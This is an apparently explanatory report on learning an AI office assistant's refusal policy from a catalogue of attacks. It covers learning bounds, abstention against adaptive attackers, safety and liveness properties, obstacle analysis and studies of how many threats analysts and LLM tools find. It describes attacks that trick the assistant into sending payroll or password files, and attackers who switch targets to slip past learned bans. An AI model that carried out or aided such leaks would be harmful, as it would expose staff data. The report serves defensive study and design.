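Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that no more than 10% of attacks will get through (ε = 0.1). If rules can only ban whole kinds of document, there are 32 candidates, and the learner needs about (3.47 + 3.00) / 0.1 ≈ 65 attacks. If any set of pairs could be the right one, there are 2⁶⁰ candidates, and the learner needs about 446 attacks.

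The table compares four assumptions. Each gives a family of candidates that is closed under intersection, so the learner can choose the smallest candidate that stops the six attacks.

| What the policy may ban | Candidates | Attacks needed for 10% error at 95% confidence | Pairs blocked after the six attacks | Rightly refused | Wrongly refused | Wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of pairs | 2⁶⁰ | 446 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
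| One group of document kinds to one group of recipients | 126,946 | 148 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Whole recipients | 4,096 | 114 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 24 |
| Whole document kinds | 32 | 65 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 18 |

The same six attacks lead to four different policies under four different assumptions about which policies are possible. If any set of pairs is possible, the true policy is sure to be a candidate, but the learner can't generalise and blocks only what is already in the catalogue. The three more restrictive assumptions let the learner conclude much more from each attack, but they all exclude the designer's real policy.

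A learner could need 446 attacks to identify 40 pairs to refuse because random attacks repeat, and common ones may appear dozens of times before a rare one appears at all. The bound is therefore on the number of incidents, including repeats, whereas a catalogue usually lists each attack once, however often it happened. Removing the duplicates also removes the frequency information that the guarantee depends on.

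The formula guarantees nothing for a catalogue of six, because even with 32 candidates, setting m = 6 gives an upper limit of 108% on the error. Since this is only an upper limit, a learner may need fewer examples than the formula suggests. *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed* (2014) takes up Warmuth's conjecture that choosing the smallest candidate requires fewer examples than the best general bound suggests.

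A few well-chosen attacks can also lead to the same policy as many random ones. Natarajan shows that each non-empty candidate in a closed family has a "signature", a set of at most log₂|H| examples for which it is the smallest candidate that fits. If the policy bans whole kinds of document, a signature needs at most five examples, one for each kind. One payroll attack and one password attack would then lead to the same policy as all six attacks in the catalogue. If any set of pairs is possible, however, the signature of the designer's policy is the full list of 40 refusals. Choosing a signature also requires already knowing the policy.

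### When the assumption is wrong

A learner who mistakenly assumes that the office assistant's designer decides by document kind alone will ban payroll files and password lists outright. The learner will then wrongly refuse two pairs and wrongly permit 18 others, all involving contracts or project reports.

More attacks would fix only one of these problems. Suppose the catalogue gains one attack on a contract and one on a project report. The smallest policy that fits the catalogue then bans four whole kinds of document, or 48 pairs. It blocks everything the designer wanted blocked, but wrongful refusals rise from two to eight. One of the eight blocks sending project reports to the manager, so the assistant can no longer deliver the Friday report.

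The bound on the number of attacks still holds here, because its derivation assumes only that some candidate policy stops every attack, not that the true policy is a candidate. A ban on everything always stops every attack. After 65 random attacks, the designer could still be 95% confident that no more than 10% of similar attacks would get through. However, the guarantee against wrongful refusals fails. A longer list of attacks can't expose that failure, because the policy keeps stopping every attack on the list. Somebody has to notice a wrongful refusal, such as the accountant not receiving the payroll file.

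### When attackers change their choices

The bound applies only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the catalogue. Suppose the company has recorded 65 attacks, all aimed at payroll files or password lists, and has banned both. The designer can then be confident that attacks on contracts and project reports made up at most 10% of all attacks at the time. But if the ban leads attackers to switch to contracts, every attack will succeed, because contracts are not banned.

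Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, describe the general problem that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. They trained a classifier to recognise eight lower-case letters in handwriting, found one example of each that it misread, and made 3,000 almost identical copies of each example by slightly changing one pixel. These copies made up half of a test set. SelectiveNet, an existing system that can decline to classify doubtful cases, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on this set. Each copy looked normal by itself, and SelectiveNet had no way to detect that the same odd letter had appeared thousands of times.

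Goldwasser and colleagues also offer the best reply to the problem. They prove that a learner can limit its errors on *any* test cases, even if the adversary knows the learner's rule and method, provided that the learner may abstain and can see a batch of test cases before deciding where to do so. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule that fits the labelled training examples.
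2. Receive the batch of test cases, without labels.
3. Look for another candidate rule that agrees with the chosen one on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test cases.
4. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat from step 3 until no such rival remains.

This works because the true rule is itself a candidate and fits all the training examples. If the chosen rule were wrong about many of the remaining test cases, the true rule would be the sort of rival the algorithm looks for in step 3, so it would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so with enough of them it will seldom abstain on new cases that resemble them.

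With such a guarantee, switching to contracts would no longer work against the office's assistant. A burst of requests for contracts would appear in the batch, the candidate policies would differ on how to handle them, and the assistant would pass them to a person.

This protection requires many more labelled examples. The number depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family contains every possible combination of verdicts. For bans on whole document kinds, d is 5. When training and test cases come from the same source, the number of labelled examples grows roughly as d/ε. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues needs roughly d/ε², and they prove that for some families no method can do substantially better. With d = 5, a 10% limit on errors and on false abstentions, and 95% confidence,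 their formula gives about 15,000 labelled examples and assumes an equally large batch of test cases. The earlier bound gives 65 attacks.

Waiting for a batch is a particular problem for an agent. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could run its image detector once a day and take down offensive pictures afterwards, but an office assistant can't take back a password list that it sent that morning.

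The proven limit on how often the learner abstains is the abstention rate on ordinary cases plus a measure of how far the test cases differ from the training cases. If the two sets of cases have nothing in common, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing. A learner that has only a catalogue of attacks is almost in this position, because legitimate requests never appear among its training examples. In the office, a ban on payroll files and password lists fits all six attacks, and so does a ban on everything. These two policies disagree about every brochure, project report and contract. If such documents made up most of a day's mail, Rejectron would abstain on all of them, and someone would have to approve each one by hand.

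Finally, the guarantee requires the true rule to be a candidate and to stay the same between training and testing. In Goldwasser and colleagues' analysis, if even the best candidate may have an error rate as high as 2%, no learner can guarantee that its errors on the test cases and its abstentions on ordinary cases will both stay below 5%. The paper leaves open the case where the designer changes their mind about who should see contracts, which makes the labels on the old examples wrong.

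## Which parts of a designer's intent an attack can reveal

Both the six attacks on the office assistant and the table of 60 verdicts concern single emails. Designers also want things that don't fit into such a table, like the Friday report. Some of these could never appear in a catalogue of attacks, however long, because no record of an attack could prove that the assistant had failed to deliver them.

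The table below lists six things the office's designer might want and the evidence that would prove each was breached. A log here is a complete record of what the assistant did up to some moment.

| What the designer wants | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends no password list to anyone | One log, up to the moment it sends a list |
| The manager gets the weekly report by midnight on Friday | One log, up to midnight on Friday |
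| Every job applicant eventually gets an answer | No log of any length |
| Replies to suppliers never depend on the board's secrets | Two logs, side by side |
| Nobody collects all three parts of the master password | Up to three logs, put together |
| Replies take less than a minute on average, over all time | No finite set of logs |

### Bans and duties

The first three rows rest on a distinction that Alpern and Schneider made precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, each reached by one step from the state before. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement.

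A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run breaks it, there must be an identifiable point after which no continuation could put things right. Write P for the set of compliant runs, σ for a run and σᵢ for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P,

there is an i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is outside P.

All 40 of the designer's refusals are safety properties. For example, if the assistant emails a contract to a journalist, the breach happens at a definite moment and nothing the assistant does later can undo it.

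A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Its defining feature is that hope never runs out. For every finite stretch α,

there is a continuation β such that the run αβ is in P.

A record of an attack can never prove that an agent violated a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, because every such record is finite. If an assistant has promised to answer an applicant eventually and a year has passed without an answer, it still hasn't broken its promise, because it might answer tomorrow.

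Many requirements mix safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the designer may want the assistant to get each contract checked by the manager and then send it to the board. The safety part is that no contract goes out unchecked, and the liveness part is that every contract eventually goes out. An attacker who tricks the assistant into skipping the check reveals only the safety part.

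This classification depends on how a designer divides up the properties. Alpern and Schneider also prove that, for any program with more than one possible state, every property is the combination of *two liveness properties*. For example, a designer could replace the ban on sending password lists with two sentences: "the assistant never sends a password list, or it eventually goes idle for good" and "the assistant never sends a password list, or it eventually becomes busy for good". No finite log can show a violation of either sentence. But the assistant can't end up both idle and busy for good, so together the sentences amount to the original ban, which a single email can violate. An attack therefore has to be judged against everything the designer wants, taken together.

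### The Friday report

The Friday report is a duty with a deadline. The assistant can comply until midnight on Friday but not after, so a log that runs past midnight can prove a breach. The deadline therefore makes the duty a safety property.

That makes the omission provable, but somebody still has to notice it. If the assistant forgot the report one Friday, that day's log would contain nothing but ordinary mail, and only someone who already knew about the report would notice it was missing. Even then, nobody would add the omission to a catalogue of attacks unless an attacker had caused it.

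Denial-of-service attacks do cause such omissions. Suppose a supplier floods the assistant with 50,000 messages one Friday and the report never goes out. A reader who finds this attack in the catalogue can infer that the assistant had work to do that day, since otherwise the flood would have done little harm. Sometimes the duty is obvious from the attack. Van Lamsweerde mentions reports of denial-of-service attacks on medical records that prevented urgent surgery from being done under the right conditions, from which a reader can tell that surgeons must be able to open the records.

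The flood in the office is harder to interpret because it delays everything, including brochures and replies to applicants. Van Lamsweerde's general template for availability goals requires that anyone who needs a piece of information and is authorized to use it can do so within d units of time. The flood suggests that some goal of this form exists, but the designer still has to specify that the person is the manager, the information is the weekly report and the deadline is midnight. If no attacker has a reason to delay the report, the catalogue won't contain even this hint.

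### Leaks that no single run can prove

The last three rows of the table concern several runs at once, as do many security policies, which Clarkson and Schneider (2008) point out in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. To check one, an engineer asks whether the whole set of runs that a system can produce is acceptable.

Their main example is noninterference, a policy under which the actions of people with access to secrets have no effect on what everyone else can observe. Suppose a supplier asks the assistant whether the manager can meet next week. The assistant normally offers Tuesday, but when the board's files contain a plan to drop the supplier, it replies that the manager is busy. Each reply is harmless by itself, since managers are often busy, and the supplier learns something only from the difference between them. If the assistant always behaves the same way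 in the same circumstances, two logs that differ only in the board's files and the reply prove the leak. The political party's website revealed who its members were in the same way, because only addresses with an account produced the error message.

A catalogue can include such an attack only if the entry describes the whole series of requests rather than one exchange. Clarkson and Schneider also consider a secret split into k shares, where the system must never output all k shares across its runs. Proving a breach can take k logs, each of which may show no breach on its own.

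For other hyperproperties, even an unlimited supply of finite logs isn't enough to show a violation. One example is a requirement that the assistant's average reply time be below a minute. However slow the assistant has been so far, enough quick replies later could bring the average down. A maximum time for each reply would instead be an ordinary safety property, which a single reply over the limit would violate.

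The same difficulty affects some leak policies for systems that can behave differently in identical circumstances. One such policy, generalised noninterference, requires that for any two possible runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the publicly visible events of the second. Suppose the supplier has heard only "busy" in weeks when the board was planning to drop the firm. The company can always answer that "Tuesday" was also possible in those weeks and hasn't come up yet.

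Rules written against attacks can make leaks worse. A rule removes some of the assistant's possible behaviours, which can never violate a safety property but can violate a policy against leaks. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the secret. If an engineer removes the first two options, every output reveals the secret.

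### When a list of failures is complete

Obstacle analysis also gives a positive result. It starts with a stated goal and works out everything that could defeat it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier set out the method in 2000 in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. Obstacles include equipment failures, human mistakes and threats to security goals.

Let G be the goal and Dom the known facts about the domain, such as physical laws and regulations. The symbol ⊨ means "logically entails" and ¬ means "not". A condition O is an obstacle to G if

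{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G, and

{O, Dom} ⊭ false.

The first line means that the goal fails whenever O occurs. The second means that O is consistent with the known facts, so it could happen. A set of obstacles O₁, …, Oₙ is domain-complete if

{¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

In other words, the domain facts, together with the absence of every listed obstacle, guarantee the goal.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an example that goes back to a real incident with a plane. The pilot should be able to use reverse thrust, which slows the plane, whenever the plane is moving on the runway. The software enables it when the wheels are turning. This works only if the wheels of a plane moving on the runway always turn, so take that as G. There are three obstacles:

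- O₁: the plane is moving on the runway, but its wheels are not out.
- O₂: the plane is moving on the runway with blocked wheels.
- O₃: the plane is moving on the runway and aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water).

The first three domain facts are that a plane's wheels turn only if they are out, only if nothing blocks them and only if the plane isn't aquaplaning. The fourth is that the wheels turn if the plane is moving on the runway and meets all three conditions.

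If none of the obstacles occurs, any plane moving on the runway has its wheels out and unblocked, and it isn't aquaplaning. By the fourth fact its wheels turn, so G holds and the list is complete.

Without O₃, the list is incomplete. A plane could slide along a wet runway with its wheels out and unblocked but not turning. Neither of the remaining obstacles would occur and all four facts would be true, but the entailment would fail.

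Removing a fact can have the same effect. If we put O₃ back and delete the fourth fact, a plane on a dry runway, with its wheels out and unblocked, could have wheels that fail to turn for some unknown reason without contradicting anything in Dom. The list of obstacles hasn't changed, but it is no longer complete. Van Lamsweerde and Letier emphasise that completeness is always relative to what engineers know about the domain.

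Any one obstacle defeats the goal, and if the list of obstacles is complete, the goal holds whenever none of them occurs. Someone who had never heard of the goal could therefore use the list to judge every case in the domain correctly, as long as the domain facts were correct.

The office's equivalent would be a catalogue of all 40 refusals, with an assurance that it is complete. That assurance reduces the number of policies that fit the catalogue from about a million to one. But to prove that the catalogue is complete, an engineer has to show that it entails G, which requires already knowing G. Obstacle analysis can therefore check a list of failures against a stated goal but can't discover an unstated goal from the list.

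### How engineers find the obstacles

The basic method is to negate the goal and look for facts about what the goal requires. In the runway example, the negated goal is that the plane is moving but its wheels aren't turning. Wheels turn only if they are out, which gives the obstacle O₁. The next two facts give the other two obstacles in the same way.

An engineer can also complete any list immediately by adding a catch-all obstacle, "the goal fails and none of the other obstacles has occurred". This satisfies the definition but doesn't help much, so the engineer then checks whether the catch-all could happen. The fourth fact rules it out on the runway. Without that fact, the engineer would have to investigate what else can stop a wheel.

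Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their techniques on the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, which failed badly twice in late 1992. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that occurred in those failures and many others that could have occurred. An inquiry had published its findings years earlier, so this is evidence that engineers can derive real failures from stated goals, but not that they would have predicted these failures. Many of the obstacles did not involve attackers. For example, a crew might get lost in unfamiliar territory, or one ambulance might take an order meant for another.

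Van Lamsweerde and Letier also say that what people want is much easier to elicit than what they don't want. This seems to contradict Sindre and Opdahl, who found that customers talk more readily about their worries than about security requirements. The two claims may be about different tasks, though. A worried customer can quickly name a few bad outcomes, but an analyst who wants to know whether the list is complete needs a goal to check it against.

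Obstacles can also show designers that a stated goal is unrealistic. For example, a breakdown defeats the goal that every ambulance sent to an incident gets there. Engineers can weaken this goal to cover only ambulances that don't break down, but they then have to strengthen a related goal, so that every incident gets an ambulance that doesn't break down on the way. In cases like this, the analysis leads people to state intentions they hadn't expressed before, because it gives them a specific question to answer.

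### Adding attackers, and automating the search

Van Lamsweerde's anti-models, from 2004, extend obstacle analysis to people who create obstacles on purpose. The analyst negates a security goal to get an "anti-goal", then asks who would benefit from it and why they would want it. The analyst then breaks the anti-goal down until each part is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software. Countermeasures become new goals, which the analyst can examine in the same way.

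In van Lamsweerde's example of an online bank, the goal is that no unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. An attacker could start with an account number and try different PINs, which banks usually prevent by allowing only about three attempts. Because the relation between account numbers and PINs is symmetrical, the analysis also produces the reverse attack, in which someone picks one PIN and tries it on many account numbers. A limit on attempts per account doesn't stop this second attack, which matches one that other researchers had reported against a real bank. An engineer with a catalogue of only the first attack could easily have stopped at the usual limit.

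The analyst could find the second attack because the goal had already been written, with "unauthorised" defined. Van Lamsweerde's template for confidentiality goals leaves that definition blank, and for the bank the analyst defined the authorised people as the account's owner, the owner's proxy and the account manager. Someone working from the catalogue is still trying to work out who is authorised to see the office's payroll files. Asking why an attacker wants them doesn't answer that. A journalist may want the payroll file for a story, but that doesn't explain why the company objects.

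Van Lamsweerde had tried anti-models on only four case studies, and left open when the cycle of goals, attacks and countermeasures ends. In one study, of an online shop, the analysis started with the shop sending an item that nobody pays for. This is the failure of an ordinary business goal, and it didn't come from the standard list of security goals, such as confidentiality and integrity.

*Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that automates much of the search for obstacles. The tool models everything that could happen according to the known facts. It then finds one run that breaks the goal and one that meets it, and a learning program looks for conditions that explain the difference. An engineer chooses the likely and serious obstacles from these conditions, and can add new facts. The tool assumes that the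 chosen obstacles don't occur and searches again, until no run breaks the goal.

One example from Alrajeh and colleagues is the goal that a train stops when the signal is set to stop. The facts in their model are that a train stops only if the driver responds and only if the signal is visible. In the first round, the tool finds the obstacle that the driver doesn't respond, and in the second, that the signal isn't visible. They then treat the list of obstacles as complete. Brake failure would also violate the goal, but the model doesn't include brakes. Automation makes engineers less likely to overlook a consequence of the known facts, but someone still has to supply those facts.

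On the ambulance system, the tool found all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus some new ones. The new ones included ambulances losing their assignment to an incident, which Alrajeh and colleagues link to allocation errors described by the inquiry. But in both studies, people had written down the goals before the search began.

### Two goals behind the same attacks

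Working backwards from attacks to a goal is much harder, because one attack can defeat many different goals. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that their definition allows the same obstacle to obstruct several goals. For example, "payroll never leaves the company" and "payroll goes only to people entitled to it" would each explain the three payroll attacks in the office catalogue.

| Who asks for a payroll file | "Never leaves the company" | "Only to people entitled to it" |
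|---|---|---|
| Journalist, supplier or unknown outside address (the three attacks) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Customer or job applicant | Refuse | Refuse |
| Payroll office | Allow | Allow |
| Manager, teammate, other department, IT desk or board | Allow | Refuse |
| Outside accountant | Refuse | Allow |

The two goals require the same response to all three attacks but differ on 6 of the 12 recipients. Adding attacks by customers and job applicants would lengthen the catalogue without helping anyone choose between the goals. An attack by a nosy teammate would help, because it would show that the designer wants more than to keep payroll inside the company. No attack could show that the accountant should receive the file, since the accountant's request isn't an attack.

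We could know the right verdict for all 12 recipients and still not know the designer's reason. Suppose the designer's rule allows payroll files to go only to the payroll office and the current accounting firm, which it identifies by name. Today this rule gives the same verdicts as the goal about entitlement. If the company later changes accountants, the rule will still allow payroll files to go to the old firm and will forbid sending them to the new one. No attack from before the change could distinguish the rule from the goal, because until then they forbid exactly the same things.

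## How many threats trained analysts find

In a real company, somebody would have to think of the six attacks in the office assistant's catalogue, and an attack that nobody thinks of can't lead to a rule. Researchers have measured how much analysts miss by giving several people the same system to analyse and comparing the threats each person finds with a longer reference list. The usual measure is recall, the share of the threats on that list that an analyst finds.

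### Ten teams and one newspaper

The most detailed figures come from Scandariato and colleagues, who observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. The main results are from the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams used STRIDE to analyse a digital publishing system. Journalists and editors use the system to produce an online newspaper, subscribers read it, and advertisers place personalised ads in it.

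The students had three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish the work at home. Each team could analyse all or part of the system, but every team had to use STRIDE's checklists, called threat trees.

On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that were wrong. Mean precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81. Mean recall, the share of correct threats that the team found, was only 0.36.

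| Team | Elements in the team's diagram | Correct threats found | Threats overlooked | Incorrect threats | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 37% |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 29% |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 23 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 21% |
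| 10 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% |

Two strong teams raised the average recall. The median was 26%, and eight of the ten teams found less than 40% of the threats. Team 9 found almost all the threats, but it had the smallest diagram and reported the most incorrect threats.

The researchers looked for a particular threat that the teams kept forgetting but found none. Their impression was that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. Denial of service, the category that might remind an analyst of the Friday report, has as many as 20 threats to consider. It had the most omissions, with almost three threats missed for every one found.

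The teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on the task, and the number of correct threats they found had no detectable link with the hours spent, though with only ten teams, a link would have had to be strong to show up. A full analysis, which applies every relevant threat to every element of a diagram, would have taken much longer. It would produce an average of 214 threats, and Scandariato and colleagues estimate that a single analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

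The students also seemed not to realise how much they had missed. They rated the first two steps of STRIDE as easy and the last two as normal, and they struck the researchers as over-confident in discussions at their final exams. Nobody asked the students directly how complete they thought their lists were, so this is only suggestive. However, the teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to find more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

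In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that had login and access controls. They drew much larger diagrams and spent nearly three times as long, but their mean recall was 0.31.

### What counts as an overlooked threat

Two of the researchers, both security experts, scored the reports. They first decided which threats in the trees could apply to the publishing system, assuming, as the students had to, that it had no login or access controls, kept no logs and did not encrypt its connections. They then read each report separately and counted an applicable threat as overlooked if the team had given no example of it. A team that described eavesdropping on one connection didn't have to repeat it for the others. The two experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats that the teams reported, and settled those cases by discussion.

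The reference list is therefore also a catalogue of attacks. A threat missing from the trees could not count as overlooked, however serious it was. The experts also couldn't give a team credit for finding it, because a correct threat had to match one in the trees. The trees come from a book published in 2006, before anyone tried to hijack a language model by hiding instructions in an email.

This means that an analyst's recall can be much higher than the intent coverage of the resulting policy. Suppose a reference list for the office contains 30 of the designer's 40 refusals, with one threat for each document-recipient pair. If the policy blocks just the pairs that the analyst finds, then

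intent coverage = recall × (share of the designer's refusals on the reference list).

With a recall of 0.36, this gives 0.36 × 30/40 = 27%. Even an analyst who found everything on the list would reach only 75%. A broader rule could cover more, but the list alone wouldn't justify it.

### Different techniques find different threats

In *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, Opdahl and Sindre (2009) had 63 students try both methods. The results suggested that people find more threats with attack trees, but Scandariato and colleagues point out that the experiment did not assess whether those threats were correct or relevant.

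*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again tended to help people identify more threats, but misuse cases tended to bring out threats associated with earlier stages of development, so the paper recommends using both. These comparisons show which technique finds more threats, but not how many threats each one misses.

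Methods made for AI systems differ in the same way. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, partly using language models. They checked the results against OWASP's top ten risks for language model applications. The three methods found different threats and gave limited support for finding problems with software suppliers or the system's users.

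In one version of STRIDE, the analyst examines each element of the diagram; in the other, each interaction, such as one device sending a command to another. Tuma and Scandariato compared the versions in 2018 with 110 students. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs.

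| | By element, 2018 | By interaction, 2018 | By element, replication | By interaction, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats per team | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Mean precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Mean hours taken | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.27 | 1.91 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision between the two versions. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the versions were equivalent, but could not establish that they were. They did not measure recall. They report that the original experiment found a significant difference in recall, but a 2019 paper by Tuma and others reports that it found none.

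The replication is better evidence of how much the results depend on the conditions. Its teams were about half the size of the original ones and had about half as much time, and they found fewer than half as many correct threats. Two of the 22 teams found none. One team had 63 incorrect threats. Precision was low partly because the researchers marked a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description or their assumptions.

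### Do professionals miss less?

Most of these analysts were students working on short exercises, and a professional who knows the system might do much better. Scandariato and colleagues reply that their students were motivated, since the project made up about half of their grade. They add that the students had more training than is usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners have had two hours or less.

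Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. They recruited seven people from the automotive industry, all but one of them experienced in threat analysis, and split them into two teams. Each team had a facilitator, at least one security expert and someone who knew the technology well. The teams analysed a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units, in two sessions of up to three hours. One team used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first decide which assets matter most and then look only for threats to those.

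| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |

Neither team reported an incorrect threat, although 15 of the STRIDE team's entries were too vague to assess. The professionals were therefore more precise than the students, but each team missed many threats the other found. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early and missed four high-priority threats, for one of which it had written "Repudiation is not a problem."

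Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but the overlap allows a rough estimate. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many fish in a second catch have marks. Here the STRIDE team found 6 of the eSTRIDE team's 13 threats. If it found the same share of all the threats, the total is

12 × 13 / 6 = 26.

The teams would then have found 46% and 50% of the threats, and both would have missed seven. This assumes that the teams searched independently and that every threat was equally easy to find. If some threats are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher. But eSTRIDE is designed to skip minor threats, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Two teams are also too few to separate the effect of the technique from that of the people, and some of the researchers had helped invent eSTRIDE.

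*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (2019) compared graduate students with security experts on the same case, using diagrams that connect an unwanted event to its causes and consequences. Together, the students found most of the threats that the experts identified, plus others that the experts didn't. However, the task had a clear scope and a familiar setting, and the result describes the students as a group, so a company that relies on one analyst can't expect the same coverage.

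Professionals may have more time than participants in an experiment but don't necessarily use it. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). The practitioners preferred short sessions, because developers lose interest in long ones, and often used STRIDE as a loose prompt instead of working through its table. They generally had no strict criteria for finishing an analysis, and usually ended a session when nobody had new ideas or the team had covered every element. Documentation was often out of date, and few teams returned to a threat model later.

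One interviewee thought that development teams could do the work themselves after seeing it once, except for the "last 5%" that security experts notice. This was a figure of speech, but it is far from the omissions that researchers have measured. The objection about students is fair for the exact figure of 0.36, but the evidence from practice gives little reason to think that professional lists are close to complete.

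### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Analysts also leave threats out on purpose, because their assumptions make them impossible or unimportant. In the newspaper study, one team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that the newspaper shared its storage with other systems, which added ways for information to leak. Both teams wrote down their assumptions, so the experts could adjust the reference list.

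Tuma and colleagues found that their professionals relied on assumptions both to justify and to dismiss threats, but the STRIDE team did not document all of its assumptions. The eSTRIDE team considered three of the threats that only the STRIDE team reported, but judged the attacks infeasible and noted "No interesting attack scenario." Someone who saw only the list of threats would not know whether the team had dismissed those three or never thought of them. The difference matters when inferring what a designer wants, because the designer may still want a dismissed threat refused.

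An assumption about how engineers will set up a system can affect many threats. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to a protocol that lets software agents make payments for people, and specifies which of five system designs each threat applies to. In one design, the shopper's agent and the merchant's agent get their tools from the same server, so an attacker who takes over that server may interfere with both sides of a sale. An analyst who assumed the agents used separate servers would have no reason to list this attack.

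The most basic assumptions may be the easiest to miss. Before their STRIDE analysis, Scandariato and colleagues' third-year teams had to write requirements for authentication (checking who a user is) and authorisation (deciding what that user may do). All four teams assumed that some form of authentication existed. They wrote rules for customers and advertisers, but no team defined an authenticated customer, and none of their authorisation rules covered deleting information.

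After the analysis, the teams improved their requirements by adding passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. Four teams are not much evidence, but the change fits Sindre and Opdahl's view that misuse cases give analysts new ideas. The office's table of 60 verdicts also lacks a way to establish identity. Its verdicts depend on who will receive a document, so a caller can exploit the table by posing as the IT desk.

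### Language models as analysts

A language model might find threats that analysts miss when they get tired or bored with a checklist. Recent results vary with the list of threats that researchers use to judge the model's output.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on two applications that developers had deliberately filled with security flaws, a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities and a banking application with 63. They used these flaws instead of expert lists because experts disagree and overlook threats. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, received diagrams and descriptions of each application but not the list of flaws. An expert then checked, for each flaw, whether at least one of the tool's threats described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

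The tool covered all 7 flaws in the cloud application. It covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws from a diagram alone, and 58 (92%) when the researchers combined the results of two prompts with extra documentation. A Microsoft tool that doesn't use a language model covered 4 of the 7 cloud flaws and 35 of the 63 bank flaws, and missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support.

These shares are much higher than the students', but the scoring was also more generous. Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100%, just as a policy that blocks everything has perfect intent coverage. They had also built the winning tool. GPT-5 may have seen the two applications during training, since both are public, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

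The bank can also be used to check the fish-counting method, because the true total is known. The two prompts covered 54 and 52 flaws, and together they found 58. Both missed the same five, so the true total is 63. If the combined result includes everything on either list, the lists shared 48 flaws, and the estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5. This would wrongly suggest that the prompts had found nearly all the flaws. Agreement between two analysts is therefore weak evidence of completeness if they are likely to miss the same flaws, as two runs of one model are.

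Language models have done worse against lists made by people. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models, produced by six tools for two systems with biometric login, with four reference lists based on the work of novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats that were not among the 745, but their work lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

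Combining several models may help. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that groups of language-model agents that imitate a team discussion can identify privacy threats more accurately and comprehensively. Newer models are stronger than o1, o3 and GPT-5, so the best current tools can probably find more than these studies show.

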